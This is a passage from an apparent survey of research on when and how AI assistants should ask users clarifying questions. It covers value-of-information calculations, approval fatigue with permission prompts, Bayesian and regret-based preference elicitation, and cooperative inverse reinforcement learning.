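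*Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (2023), a related study, found that middling questions also did harm, and concluded that people may be better off with no question in such cases. The two studies agree about good and bad questions but disagree about middling ones. In web search, users can ignore a poor question because the results appear whether or not they answer. An assistant that stops until it gets a reply doesn't give them that choice, so a poor question probably does more harm there than these figures suggest. An assistant that is unsure whether its question is any good should treat that doubt as a reason not to ask.

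### Putting design decisions to programmers

A question can also be useful to the person answering it. Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues built Aporia, a programming assistant described in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026). Before writing any code, Aporia asks the programmer a long series of yes/no questions about how a new feature should behave. For each question, it gives arguments for both answers and points to the relevant code. It keeps the answers in a list the programmer can edit and turns each answer into a set of tests.

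Fourteen programmers, eight students and six professionals, added two features to a web application for managing academic conferences. One feature controlled who could see which details of a submitted paper, and the other gave organisers a ranked list of eligible reviewers. Each programmer had 25 minutes per feature and used Aporia for one and Claude Code for the other. Both assistants ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the researchers varied which tool and which task came first.

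Afterwards, without access to the code, the programmers described the rules they thought their program followed, and the researchers compared these descriptions with what the program did. With Claude Code, 12.1% of the rules people described were wrong, such as a belief that outsiders could see nothing when they could open the PDF. With Aporia, 4.7% were wrong. People using Aporia made 13.5 times as many decisions in response to a question as they did with Claude Code, and about three times as many decisions overall. Nine of the 14 programmers said Aporia's questions had raised points they hadn't thought of.

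Despite all the questions, the programmers' ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration did not differ significantly between the two tools, although a group of 14 could easily miss a modest difference. The burden of a question was about as low as it can be, because the programmers were at their desks and already thinking about the feature, so answering didn't interrupt anything else or leave them waiting.

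The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the questions, because Aporia also had the list of decisions and the tests. Of the three features, people liked the list best and mostly skipped the tests. Kasibatla and colleagues chose tasks that were full of open decisions, and don't claim that the approach suits small, well-defined jobs such as fixing a bug. Several participants said they would rather have an ordinary agent for those. Four participants found some questions irrelevant, and one admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some.

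### Approval fatigue

Clicking yes without thinking is a much bigger problem with permission requests. The more of them an agent sends, the less closely people look at each one, an effect known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported the largest test of this effect and announced that an automated check would replace most of the agent's approval prompts.

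Users had been approving 97% of those prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this figure alone is weak evidence of how carefully anyone was reading. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers to work on code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. In 800 cases the check blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in 6 cases the tester refused a command that the check had allowed.

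Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through fastest. Fatigue can't explain why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early on. They may already have had a habit of approving prompts, or cared less because the code wasn't theirs. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the check would have blocked in the same test, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have caught all the dangerous ones.

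People who tire of prompts also turn them off. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks, and by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule to approve some commands automatically. Besides taking a second to click, each unnecessary request therefore makes the user less likely to read, or even receive, an important one.

In the folder example, a careless yes does the same damage as a misread reply. Suppose a fraction r of users say yes to "Should I delete the old drafts too?" without reading it, the rest answer truthfully, and the assistant believes every reply. The expected utility of asking, after subtracting 1 for the question, is 9 − 40r. This is higher than the 8.8 from not asking only if r is below 0.5%.

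Reversing the question removes most of the danger. If the assistant asks "Should I keep the old drafts?", a thoughtless yes leads to the narrow clean-up, and the expected utility before subtracting the cost of asking is 10 − 1.2r. Even if every user clicked yes without looking, the outcome would be no worse than if the assistant had done the narrow clean-up without asking, apart from the wasted click.

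### Asking for consent and asking for knowledge

The auto-mode comparison of 89% with 13.6% is a reason to hand routine approvals to software, but it has no bearing on whether to ask about intent. A program can check whether a command is safe, apparently better than a tired person can, but only the user knows whether they still want their old drafts.

There is also some evidence that people pay more attention when a message is about what they want. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. Part of the gap must arise because a plan contains more to object to than a routine command. In the shopping experiment by Zou and colleagues, wrong answers were about as common late in a conversation as early on, so about a dozen questions did not produce anything like the fall in attention that Anthropic saw.

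But a clarifying question that needs only a yes resembles a permission prompt, and the programmer who kept clicking yes in Aporia treated it as one. Users can approve a plan just as thoughtlessly. One programmer who used Claude Code realised, when filling in the questionnaire afterwards, that they had not approved its plan carefully enough. A question that offers two or three named alternatives gives users no default to click, so they will probably think more before answering, although none of these studies tested that directly.

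### How fast an answer loses its value

When an assistant asks a question also affects how useful the answer is. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measured this by removing a detail from complete instructions for agents. The missing detail was the goal (what to deliver), an input (where to find the data), a constraint (a rule or limit) or context. The paper tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on 84 such tasks, adapted from three benchmarks.

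The agents couldn't ask anything. Instead, a message from the "user" supplied the missing detail after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps the agent usually needed with complete instructions. A task counted as a success if at least one of three attempts worked. The table gives the success rates for two of the benchmarks, one with short tasks that need various software tools and one with repairs to real code.

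| Missing detail | Complete instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools: goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Tools: input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Tools: constraint | 12% | 17% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 12% |
| Tools: context | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Code: goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
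| Code: input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Code: constraint | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |
| Code: context | 67% | 92% | 92% | 67% | 92% | 92% | 75% |

In the tool tasks, supplying a missing goal added 38 percentage points at the 10% mark, 10 points at 30% and nothing by 70%. In one task, the user asked for data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet. The agents assumed JSON, a format meant for programs, but the user wanted CSV, which spreadsheets open directly. When told early, the agents used the right format. When told halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five steps, and by 90% all three had finished the job in the wrong format.

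Supplying missing inputs helped less to begin with (13 points at the 10% mark) and no longer helped by 70%. The tool tasks give no evidence about constraints, because the agents did no better with complete instructions. In the code tasks, the benefit of supplying a constraint fell from 25 points to 12. The results for context are too erratic to use, since they come from only 5 task-model combinations in one benchmark and 12 in the other. In the third benchmark, a simulated office, agents failed so often even with complete instructions that timing had little visible effect.

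*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* explains the decline by commitment. Let C(t) be the share of the steps taken by time t that depended on the missing detail. If the agent can't undo those steps, then:

value of the answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

A goal affects nearly every step, so C(t) should rise quickly. An input affects only the steps that use the data. The tool tasks fit this pattern, but in the code tasks an answer about the goal still added 25 points at the 90% mark. One likely reason is that an agent can rewrite code, so it could still undo its early steps.

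The code results also contradict the paper's broader claim that an answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. In the code tasks, late answers about goals, inputs and constraints all led to better results than no answer. Only late answers about inputs in the tool tasks did clearly worse, by 8 points, or about two cases out of 28. An agent that notices late that it is missing information should therefore usually still ask, if the work can be revised. Every answer in this experiment was correct, relevant and took no effort from the user, so the figures show the most that a real question could achieve.

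### Looking first or asking first

The drawback of asking at the very start is that the assistant knows least then about what it needs to ask. In another of the tool tasks, the user mentioned "the customer database" without naming the table that held the customers. The agents listed the tables, looked at the columns and eventually found it. A question would have spared them the search but taken some of the user's attention for a fact that was already in the database.

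Let s be the chance that looking first makes the question unnecessary, c the cost of the question and l the cost of looking. Looking first saves s × c on average, so it is worthwhile if s × c is greater than l plus the value the answer loses in the meantime. For the customer table, s is high and the answer keeps some value up to the halfway mark, so the assistant should look. For the spreadsheet format, the assistant should ask, because no file is likely to record what this user wants today and the answer loses most of its value by the 30% mark.

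A quick look can also improve the question. One programmer using Aporia was going to reject a limit on the number of reviewers per paper, but accepted it after seeing from the code reference that the application already had a limit of three. Looking commits the assistant to nothing if it only reads, whereas an answer loses value once the assistant has built on a guess. This suggests doing a short read-only search, then asking before making the first change, when the user has usually not yet moved on to something else. The search has to be short because the 10% mark in a 20-step task comes after two steps.

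Some gaps appear only after the work has started, when a file turns out to be missing or two instructions conflict, so the assistant could not have found them by asking questions earlier.

### One question at a time or several together

If the assistant has three questions, it can send them together or wait for each answer before asking the next. Sending them together interrupts the user only once, but asking one at a time lets the assistant drop questions that an earlier answer has settled.

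Suppose that in the folder example, the user loses 1 unit of utility per question, 0.8 from switching attention and 0.2 from reading and answering. With three questions asked together, the user then loses 0.8 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.4. Suppose also that half the time the first answer makes the other two unnecessary. If the assistant asks one at a time and the user goes back to other work after each reply, the user loses 1 on the first question and, half the time, 2 more, which averages 2. If the user stays in the conversation, they switch only once and lose an average of 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2. So an assistant should save up its questions and ask them together when the user is busy elsewhere, but ask them one at a time when the user is there and replying.

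When Kasibatla and colleagues tried out early versions of Aporia, they found that showing too many questions at once overwhelmed people, while showing too few left them idle and broke their concentration. They settled on five at a time. That suited programmers who had set aside 25 minutes for one feature, but five is probably too many for someone who just wants a folder tidied.

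## Choosing which question to ask

If a user will put up with only a few questions, the assistant has to pick them well. It can score any question it has thought of by its value of information, but it still needs ways to generate possible questions, predict how the user would answer each one, and decide when to stop. Research on *preference elicitation*, which means learning a person's preferences by asking them chosen questions, addressed these problems long before language models existed.

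### Bayesian elicitation, step by step

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes one of the clearest early examples, a program to advise pregnant women on prenatal testing. The tests can detect Down's syndrome but raise the risk of miscarriage, so the best choice depends on how each woman feels about the possible outcomes. Doctors often applied one rule to everyone, such as recommending tests to all women over 35. The program instead bases its advice on each woman's answers to its questions, and works in five steps.

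1. Start with a *prior*, a belief about the person's utilities before any questions. The program estimated its prior from the utilities that 51 pregnant women had given in an earlier study.
2. List the possible questions. The program used *standard gambles*, which ask whether the person would choose a certain outcome for sure or a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. If the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst 0, someone who prefers the sure thing gives it a utility of at least p.
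3. Predict the answers. For each question, work out how likely each answer is and what the best decision would be after it, then ask the question with the highest value of information.
4. Update the belief with the answer.
5. Stop when the expected loss from acting now falls below a chosen threshold. The loss is the gap between the best decision for this person and the one the program would recommend.

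In the folder example, the expected loss from doing the narrow clean-up is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, because there is a 0.2 probability that the user also wanted the drafts gone, in which case they lose 6 units. A perfect answer would prevent this loss, so it is worth 1.2 units. Under the stopping rule, the assistant stops asking questions once a perfect answer would be worth less than the threshold.

The program needed few questions, on average between 2.3 and 3.9 with a looser threshold and between 5.9 and 9.0 with a stricter one, depending on the woman's age. The traditional method asks a series of gambles about each outcome, and the medical model had 108 outcomes. The average loss was small, at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the worst loss under the looser threshold was 0.28. Chajewska and colleagues took the answers from the women's stored utilities instead of asking them live, and left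 some women out of the prior each time so that they could test the program on them.

### Allowing for wrong answers

That program treated every answer as true. If people sometimes answer wrongly, the assistant needs an *answer model*, which gives the probability of each answer for each possible intent.

The simplest model of a user's answers assumes a fixed error rate. If two intents are equally likely and 3% of answers are wrong, an answer in favour of one raises its probability to 0.97, and a later answer can still undo that increase. If the model made no allowance for error, one wrong answer would permanently rule out the true intent.

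People probably make more mistakes when two options are nearly as good as each other. The logistic model, one of two that Vendrov and colleagues use, reflects this. If a user compares options x and y with utilities u(x) and u(y), then:

P(user picks x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y)) ÷ τ))

The number τ (tau) sets how erratic the user's choices are. With τ = 0.1, a user picks the better option 88% of the time if it is better by 0.2, but only 62% of the time if it is better by 0.05. Close comparisons are therefore hard for the user, and the assistant learns little from them. The prenatal program mostly avoided them, although it was not designed to. Its first question was on average 0.41 away from the point where the woman would have been indifferent, on a scale from 0 to 1.

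### Questions that are useful only together

An assistant that chooses the single question with the highest value can go wrong when no question has any value by itself. Suppose a user types "send the report to Sam". There are two Sams in the address book and two versions of the report, and all four combinations are equally likely. Sending the right version to the right Sam has a utility of 10, and any other combination has a utility of 0. The assistant can also leave an unsent draft for the user to finish, which has a utility of 6. Each question lowers utility by 1.

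| Questions answered | Chance of sending correctly | Best action | Utility after the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | Leave a draft | 6 |
| Which Sam, or which version | 50% | Leave a draft | 5 |
| Both | 100% | Send | 8 |

After one answer, sending has an expected utility of only 5, so the assistant would still leave a draft. Each question alone therefore has a value of zero, and an assistant that looks only one question ahead asks nothing. But the two answers together have a value of 4, and asking both questions reduces utility by only 2.

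Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, solves this by planning the whole series of questions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model of step-by-step decisions in which the agent can't see the true state of things and has to act on a belief about it. Here the hidden state is the user's utility function, which stays the same throughout. At each step the agent either asks a question, which has a cost and changes its belief, or makes a final decision, which ends the process. Let V(b) be the value of acting now, as before, and V\*(b) the value of carrying on in the best possible way:

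V\*(b) = the larger of V(b) and the largest, over questions q, of (the sum of P(y) × V\*(b_y) over answers y − the cost of q)

The one-step method has V on the right-hand side where this formula has V\*. Because V\* appears on both sides, the value of a question includes the value of any later questions it makes worthwhile. (Boutilier also gives slightly less weight to later steps, which this version leaves out.)

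His own example has six outcomes arranged in a ring. The user loves two neighbouring outcomes and cares little for the other four, but the program doesn't know which two. It can gamble on any neighbouring pair, getting one of the two at random, or take a safe seventh outcome with a utility of about 0.75. If it learns that the user loves one particular outcome, two pairs remain possible, and gambling on either has an expected utility of about 0.73, just below the safe option. A program using the one-step method therefore never asks. Two or three error-free answers would identify the pair and raise the utility to about 0.95, and each question subtracts only 0.02.

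The drawback is that this takes a lot of computation. There are infinitely many possible utility functions, so Boutilier had to approximate V\*. Even for a problem with four outcomes, computing the approximation took over three hours on a computer of the time, although choosing each question afterwards took only hundredths of a second. The approximation was also so rough that the program often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

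Most later work has gone back to looking one question ahead, and even that can be hard. A shop with a million products has about 500 billion pairs that it could ask a customer to compare. Vendrov and colleagues avoid checking every pair by starting with imaginary products, adjusting their features until the comparison is as valuable as possible, and then substituting the nearest real products.

If an assistant has only a few questions in mind, a fix that takes less computation is to score pairs of questions as well as single ones. "Which Sam, and which version?" is worth 4 as a single message, so a one-step method would find it. If a message subtracts 0.8 for the interruption and 0.2 for each answer, the user ends up with 8.8, which is more than if the assistant asked the two questions separately.

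### Choosing without a prior

A Bayesian method needs a prior, and sometimes the assistant has no good basis for one. *Minimax regret* does without probabilities. The regret of an action is how much worse it is than the best action for the user's true intent:

regret(a, θ) = (the largest U(θ, a′) over all actions a′) − U(θ, a)

The assistant should choose the action whose largest regret, over all intents that are still possible, is smallest. In the folder example, the narrow clean-up has a regret of 0 if the user wants only the temporary files gone and 6 if they want the drafts gone too. The wide clean-up has regrets of 50 and 0 in the same two cases. The assistant should therefore choose the narrow one, because its largest regret is 6 rather than 50.

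Minimax regret differs from *maximin*, which picks the action with the best worst case. Suppose one hotel has a utility of 5 for any traveller, while another has a utility of 4 for someone who only needs a bed and 20 for someone who wants a pool. Maximin picks the first hotel because its worst case is 5 and the second's is 4. Minimax regret picks the second because it would leave the traveller at most 1 worse off than the first would, while the first could leave them 15 worse off than the second.

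Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, used regret to choose questions as well as actions. In their tasks, an agent moves between states and gets a reward for each action it takes in each state. The agent is given the effects of its actions on the state, but only an upper and lower limit for each reward. It asks yes/no questions such as "Is this reward at least 5?", and each answer halves the range. To choose which reward to ask about, it multiplies the width of each reward's range by how often the current plan, or the rival plan that would cause it the most regret, would earn that reward, and picks the largest result.

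In 20 randomly generated tasks with 50 unknown rewards each, this method found a provably optimal plan after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward. It found a nearly optimal plan after fewer than 50, though proving it was good took longer. At the end, the ranges still added up to 68% of their original width. A simpler method that always halved the widest range cut that total to 16% but reduced regret more slowly. The regret-based method therefore learned less about the rewards but more about what to do, which illustrates the difference between information gain and the value of information.

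A hundred questions would be far too many for someone who wants a folder tidied. The simulated answers also contained no errors, and Regan and Boutilier leave the problem of wrong answers to later work. This is a serious omission because a single wrong answer could permanently exclude the true reward.

Ignoring probabilities has another drawback. Even if only one user in a thousand wanted the drafts deleted, the narrow clean-up would have a maximum regret of 6. Asking would reduce that to 1, the penalty for asking, so an assistant using minimax regret would ask all thousand users. An assistant with even a rough idea of what people usually want would do better to use it.

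### Adding a language model to a Bayesian one

Older methods also needed someone to list in advance which features of a decision matter, and their questions could be stilted. In 2024, two groups used a language model to list the features and word the questions, and a conventional Bayesian program to calculate the probabilities.

In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) tested their system, OPEN, on recommending news articles. GPT-4 listed ten features, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranked them by importance to set the prior. A Bayesian program then picked the comparison with the highest information gain, and GPT-4 turned it into a natural question with example articles. After five minutes of questions, the system predicted which article a person would prefer in each of 15 pairs from the *New York Times*.

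About 40 people took part in each version of the experiment. The Bayesian program chose better comparisons than GPT-4 and, given the same questions and answers, predicted people's choices better. But the predictions became much worse when people saw the comparisons as bare lists of features, without GPT-4's wording. People's own rankings of the ten features were a poor guide to the articles they picked, which is a reason for an assistant to ask users about specific choices instead of what matters to them. The system could only ask people to compare two options, and its list of features was fixed.

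*Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (Austin, Korikov and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar system called PEBOL. For each of 100 restaurants, films or recipes, PEBOL keeps a separate estimate of how much the user would like it, along with how uncertain that estimate is. It picks a promising or uncertain item, and a language model writes a question about one aspect of it, such as whether the user likes patriotic films. Another model scores how well each of the 100 descriptions fits the answer, and PEBOL updates all the estimates.

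The score was 1 if the user's favourite came first in the list of recommendations, 1/2 if it came second, and so on, or 0 if it was not in the top ten. After ten questions, PEBOL averaged 0.27 for restaurants, compared with 0.17 for the better of two language models working alone. The margins were much smaller for films (0.18 against 0.15) and recipes (0.17 against 0.16). When the language model was not given a list of the aspects it had already asked about, one version of PEBOL fell from 0.27 to 0.16 on restaurants, so a large part of PEBOL's advantage may have come from not repeating questions.

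Much stronger language models have appeared since, so neither experiment shows that a separate Bayesian program is still necessary.

### Letting the language model estimate everything

In January 2026, Dong and colleagues, whose guessing games appeared earlier, dropped the separate program. Their method gets every probability by prompting a language model and needs no training. At each turn, it follows these steps:

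1. The model states a probability for each intent, given the conversation so far. The method uses these to find the value of acting now.
2. The model proposes a few questions with a fixed list of possible answers. In the guessing games it proposes five yes/no questions.
3. For each question, the model predicts how the user would reply under each intent. In the animal game, this means answering the question for every animal on the list. Weighting the replies by the belief gives the probability of each answer.
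4. For each possible answer, the method adds the imagined exchange to the conversation and asks the model for its probabilities again. The value of the best action under these new probabilities shows what that answer would be worth.
5. The method averages over the answers, then subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of the question. If the best question has a positive result, the assistant asks it and starts again with the real reply. Otherwise it acts.

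Step 4 replaces Bayes' rule with the model's own judgement. The method can therefore handle ordinary language, where nobody has a formula for the probability of a reply, but the new probabilities may not be consistent with the old ones.

Dong and colleagues tested the method in four settings. Two were the guessing games, one with 100 possible animals and the other with 15 possible diseases. The medical cases came from real conversations between doctors and patients. In the third, the assistant saw five of a traveller's past flight choices and had to predict which of three new flights they would prefer. In the fourth, it shopped on a simulated website after the researchers had removed details from the request, so "buy a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" might become "buy a t-shirt".

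They compared it with four simpler approaches: never asking, always asking a set number of questions, telling the model to ask when it needed to, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The table shows their method's score next to that of the best simpler approach, with its settings chosen afterwards. The game scores combine ten animal games with one diagnosis, for a maximum of 20.

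| Setting | Model | Their method / best rival, cost 0.01 | Their method / best rival, cost 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing games | GPT-4.1 | 14.14 / 14.40 | 9.07 / 8.30 |
| Guessing games | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.38 / 5.96 | 4.05 / 3.79 |
| Flights | GPT-4.1 | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.25 / 0.22 |
| Flights | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.28 / 0.24 | 0.23 / 0.21 |
| Shopping | GPT-4.1 | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.52 / 0.54 |
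| Shopping | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.50 / 0.51 |

Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best tuned rival in 18 of 20 conditions, with a lead of up to 1.36 points. That count seems to treat small shortfalls, such as 14.14 against 14.40, as ties. The 1.36-point lead came from the separate test of question costs described earlier, in which the method scored worse than its rival at the two highest costs.

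The flight results are the most impressive. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 for each question, the method asked 1.5 questions on average and chose flights just as well as an assistant that always asked four questions. The method made little difference in the shopping test, and at the higher penalty GPT-4.1 would have done slightly better by never asking.

In the guessing games, the value-of-information method lost narrowly because it stopped asking too soon. It asked about 12 questions and got the animal right 76% of the time, while the winning approach always asked 20 and got it right 87% of the time. Eight more questions would have lowered its score by about 0.08, but the gain in accuracy would have raised it by 0.11. Looking only one question ahead could make the method stop early, since late in the game no single question may be enough to change the best guess. Overconfidence could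 have the same effect, and the scores aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian questioner

Prompting a model for every possible answer to every possible question is slow and expensive. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) do the Bayesian calculation during training instead. They wrote a small conventional program that keeps an explicit belief and asks the question with the highest information gain. They ran it on thousands of practice puzzles, then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, to reproduce its questions. In one version, the model also learned to write out the program's belief before each move.

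| Puzzle | Before training | Trained on questions only | Trained on questions and beliefs | Bayesian program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden circuits fully worked out | 0% | 92% | 93% | 100% |
| User's favourite film recommended | 3% | 9% | 35% | 41% |
| Attempts to guess a secret word | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

In the film and word puzzles, the model had to combine the answers it got as well as ask good questions. The model trained only on questions gathered much of the information it needed to recommend a film but couldn't combine it. When Li and colleagues gave its conversations to a Bayesian program, the program found the favourite film far more often than the model did. Writing out the belief helped less with circuits because each answer was already part of the solution.

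Models trained on a version of the program that asked random questions did worse on at least one measure in all three puzzles. Training on questions from a larger language model worked poorly because those questions were poor.

The skill did not carry over to new tasks. Models trained on two of the puzzles did no better on the third than the untrained model. The Bayesian program also needs a complete list of possible answers and exact rules for how each would affect the replies. Someone can write these for a word puzzle, but not for most requests to an assistant. For now, this method can make a well-defined, frequently repeated elicitation task more efficient.

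### When the model's beliefs are wrong

Any method that gets its probabilities from a language model depends on their accuracy. In the folder example, the question about disk space is worth nothing if the assistant has to act straight afterwards, because a "yes" should raise the probability that the user wants the drafts gone from 0.2 to only 0.69, which is not enough to justify deleting them. Suppose the model wrongly estimates that a "yes" would raise the probability to 0.95. The assistant then calculates that the question is worth about 0.4. If asking lowers utility by less than that, the assistant will ask and, after a "yes", delete the drafts. The true expected utility of deleting them is then about −5, compared with about 6 for leaving them alone.

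Dong and colleagues respond that their method did well even on medical diagnosis, where the model's probabilities were less accurate, and that better-calibrated models should improve it. The first point holds when the penalty for asking is small, but much less at the higher penalties where the method lost. They also tested only the model's top guess, by checking how often guesses made with, say, 80% confidence were right. Decisions about asking often depend on the less likely intents. A model can correctly give its top guess 80% and still divide the other 20% badly between a harmless intent and one that would make its planned action disastrous.

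### When the true intent is not on the list

The assistant's belief covers only the intents on its list. Bayes' rule multiplies old probabilities, so an intent that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the user says. Suppose the user wants the old drafts moved to an archive, but the assistant has considered only keeping or deleting them. If the assistant asks whether to delete them, the user might say "yes, get them out of there", and the assistant would wrongly become almost certain that the user wants them deleted.

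Similarly, in about 2% of the word puzzle games, the model trained by Li and colleagues accidentally dropped the secret word from its written list of candidates. It then repeated one wrong guess until its attempts ran out.

Dong and colleagues could not have found this problem in their guessing games, because the right animal or disease was always on the list. They say they fixed the options deliberately, to test the decision about when to ask separately from the quality of the questions, and they leave open-ended dialogue for later work. That is reasonable for a first experiment, but we can learn little from the results about requests that the assistant has misunderstood altogether.

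As a partial remedy, the assistant can let the user reject all the options by including "none of the above" in a list of choices, as Vendrov and colleagues note. It can also reserve some probability for an intent it hasn't thought of, and watch for replies that would be unlikely under every intent on its list. For example, "No, just put them somewhere else" is an unlikely reply whether the user wants the drafts left alone or deleted. After such a reply, the assistant should reconsider its list before updating its probabilities.

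### Assumed costs and simulated users

In all this work, the researchers chose a number for the cost of a question. Dong and colleagues charge the same amount for every question, although real costs depend on what the user is doing and how many questions came before. They argue that measuring mental effort is an open research problem, that a constant cost is a reasonable first approximation, and that their method would work with any other cost function. The formula does accept any cost function, but an assistant still needs a specific number to use it. In the folder example, asking about the drafts is right if it costs 1 and wrong if it costs 1.5, and nobody can currently measure a user's annoyance that precisely.

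Chajewska and colleagues avoid quantifying the burden of each question by stopping at a threshold, but someone has to choose the threshold. They suggest making estimates of that burden more realistic by assigning more to a question about a gamble close to the person's point of indifference and less to a second question in a row about the same outcome.

Of the language-model experiments in this section, only Handa and colleagues' clearly put the questions to real people. The simulated user in Li and colleagues' puzzles never made a mistake. Austin and colleagues replaced up to half of the answers with random ones, and PEBOL generally kept its lead. But the same language model wrote PEBOL's questions and played the user, so any misreading common to both roles would have gone unnoticed. Austin and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on simulated users and call for studies with people.

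Simulated users are also easier to question than real ones because they don't get bored and they have a fixed preference before the first question. They may also make too few mistakes. Boutilier assumed that 3% of answers were wrong, but in the shopping experiment described earlier, 17% were.

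## Assistance games: one plan for asking and acting

In the elicitation methods of the last section, the user only answers questions. Real users also start parts of the task themselves, correct mistakes, and choose what to show the assistant because they know it is learning from them. An assistance game models the user and the assistant as both acting in the same world towards a goal that only the user knows.

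*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the model its standard form, building on earlier work by Fern and others. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means working out what someone wants from how they behave, assuming they behave sensibly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out two problems with using it to build a helpful robot. The first is that a robot that watched someone make coffee every morning and adopted their goal would end up wanting coffee itself. This is easy to fix by designing the robot to serve the person's goal instead of copying it.

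The other problem is that someone who just makes coffee efficiently doesn't teach the robot well. Someone who wanted the robot to learn would explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is. The robot might ask about the button with the steam symbol, or try making a cup under guidance. Ordinary IRL doesn't allow for any of this, because the robot only watches.

### The rules of the game

The game goes as follows:

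1. Chance draws a starting state of the world, s, and an intent, θ, from a distribution that both players know.
2. The person sees θ. The assistant does not.
3. Both players see the current state and choose their actions, a_H for the person (the "human") and a_R for the assistant (the "robot").
4. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), and each sees what the other did. A reward is the utility gained at one step.
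5. The world moves to a new state, which depends on the old state and the two actions, and play returns to step 3. The intent stays the same.

The players want the largest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for a little less:

total = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1

The assistant asks questions and the person teaches when doing so raises the reward they share, though these rules don't require either. A question is another action, with a downside now and a benefit later, so the assistant compares it directly with carrying on or doing nothing.

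The shared reward is a strong assumption. Economists study employers and employees whose interests differ, and ask what incentives would align those interests. In an assistance game the assistant has no interests of its own, so everything that goes wrong comes from what it doesn't know.

### From two players to one planner

Games in which two cooperating players hold different information are usually very hard to solve, because each player has to consider what the other may have seen, what the other thinks they have seen, and so on. In an assistance game, however, only the person's intent is private, and it never changes.

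Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a problem for a single planner, a coordinator who sees everything that both players can see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the person a rule that assigns an action to each possible intent. The person takes the action that matches their own intent. The coordinator's problem is a POMDP, the kind of step-by-step problem with a hidden state that Boutilier used for planning questions. The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so with 10 world states and 5 intents there are only 50 hidden states.

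The assistant therefore needs to remember only the current state and its belief about θ, not how it reached that belief. When the person acts, the assistant updates its belief by Bayes' rule, using the answer model from the last section extended to cover everything the person does.

The reduced problem is still difficult. A person with 3 possible actions and 11 possible intents could follow any of 3¹¹ = 177,147 rules, and the coordinator has to pick one at every step. The coordinator is also fictional, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow an agreed policy. In practice, researchers usually fix a model of how the person behaves and look for the assistant's best response to it, which again means solving a POMDP.

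### Paperclips and staples

The paper's example shows why a person may act differently when they know that the assistant is learning. A person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The intent θ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the person values paperclips relative to staples, so p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q. At first, the robot considers every value of θ equally likely.

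The person goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each, and the game ends.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But if everyone plays that way, the robot can infer from two staples only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate of θ is then 0.25, and it makes 90 staples.

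| The person makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Choosing one of each loses the person 0.02 on their own turn but gains them 4.1 from what the robot does next, because it shows the robot much more clearly what they want.

Comparing the totals shows when this is worthwhile. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), and one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51. These totals are equal at θ = 41/92, about 0.446. By symmetry, the person should switch to two paperclips above 51/92, about 0.554. Between those values, a person who wants the best total makes one of each, although someone ignoring the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5.

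The gain is smaller than it appears in the table. Only 11% of intents fall in that range, so averaged over all intents, teaching raises the total from 69 to about 69.3. The example proves that efficient behaviour and informative behaviour can differ, but not that they usually differ by much.

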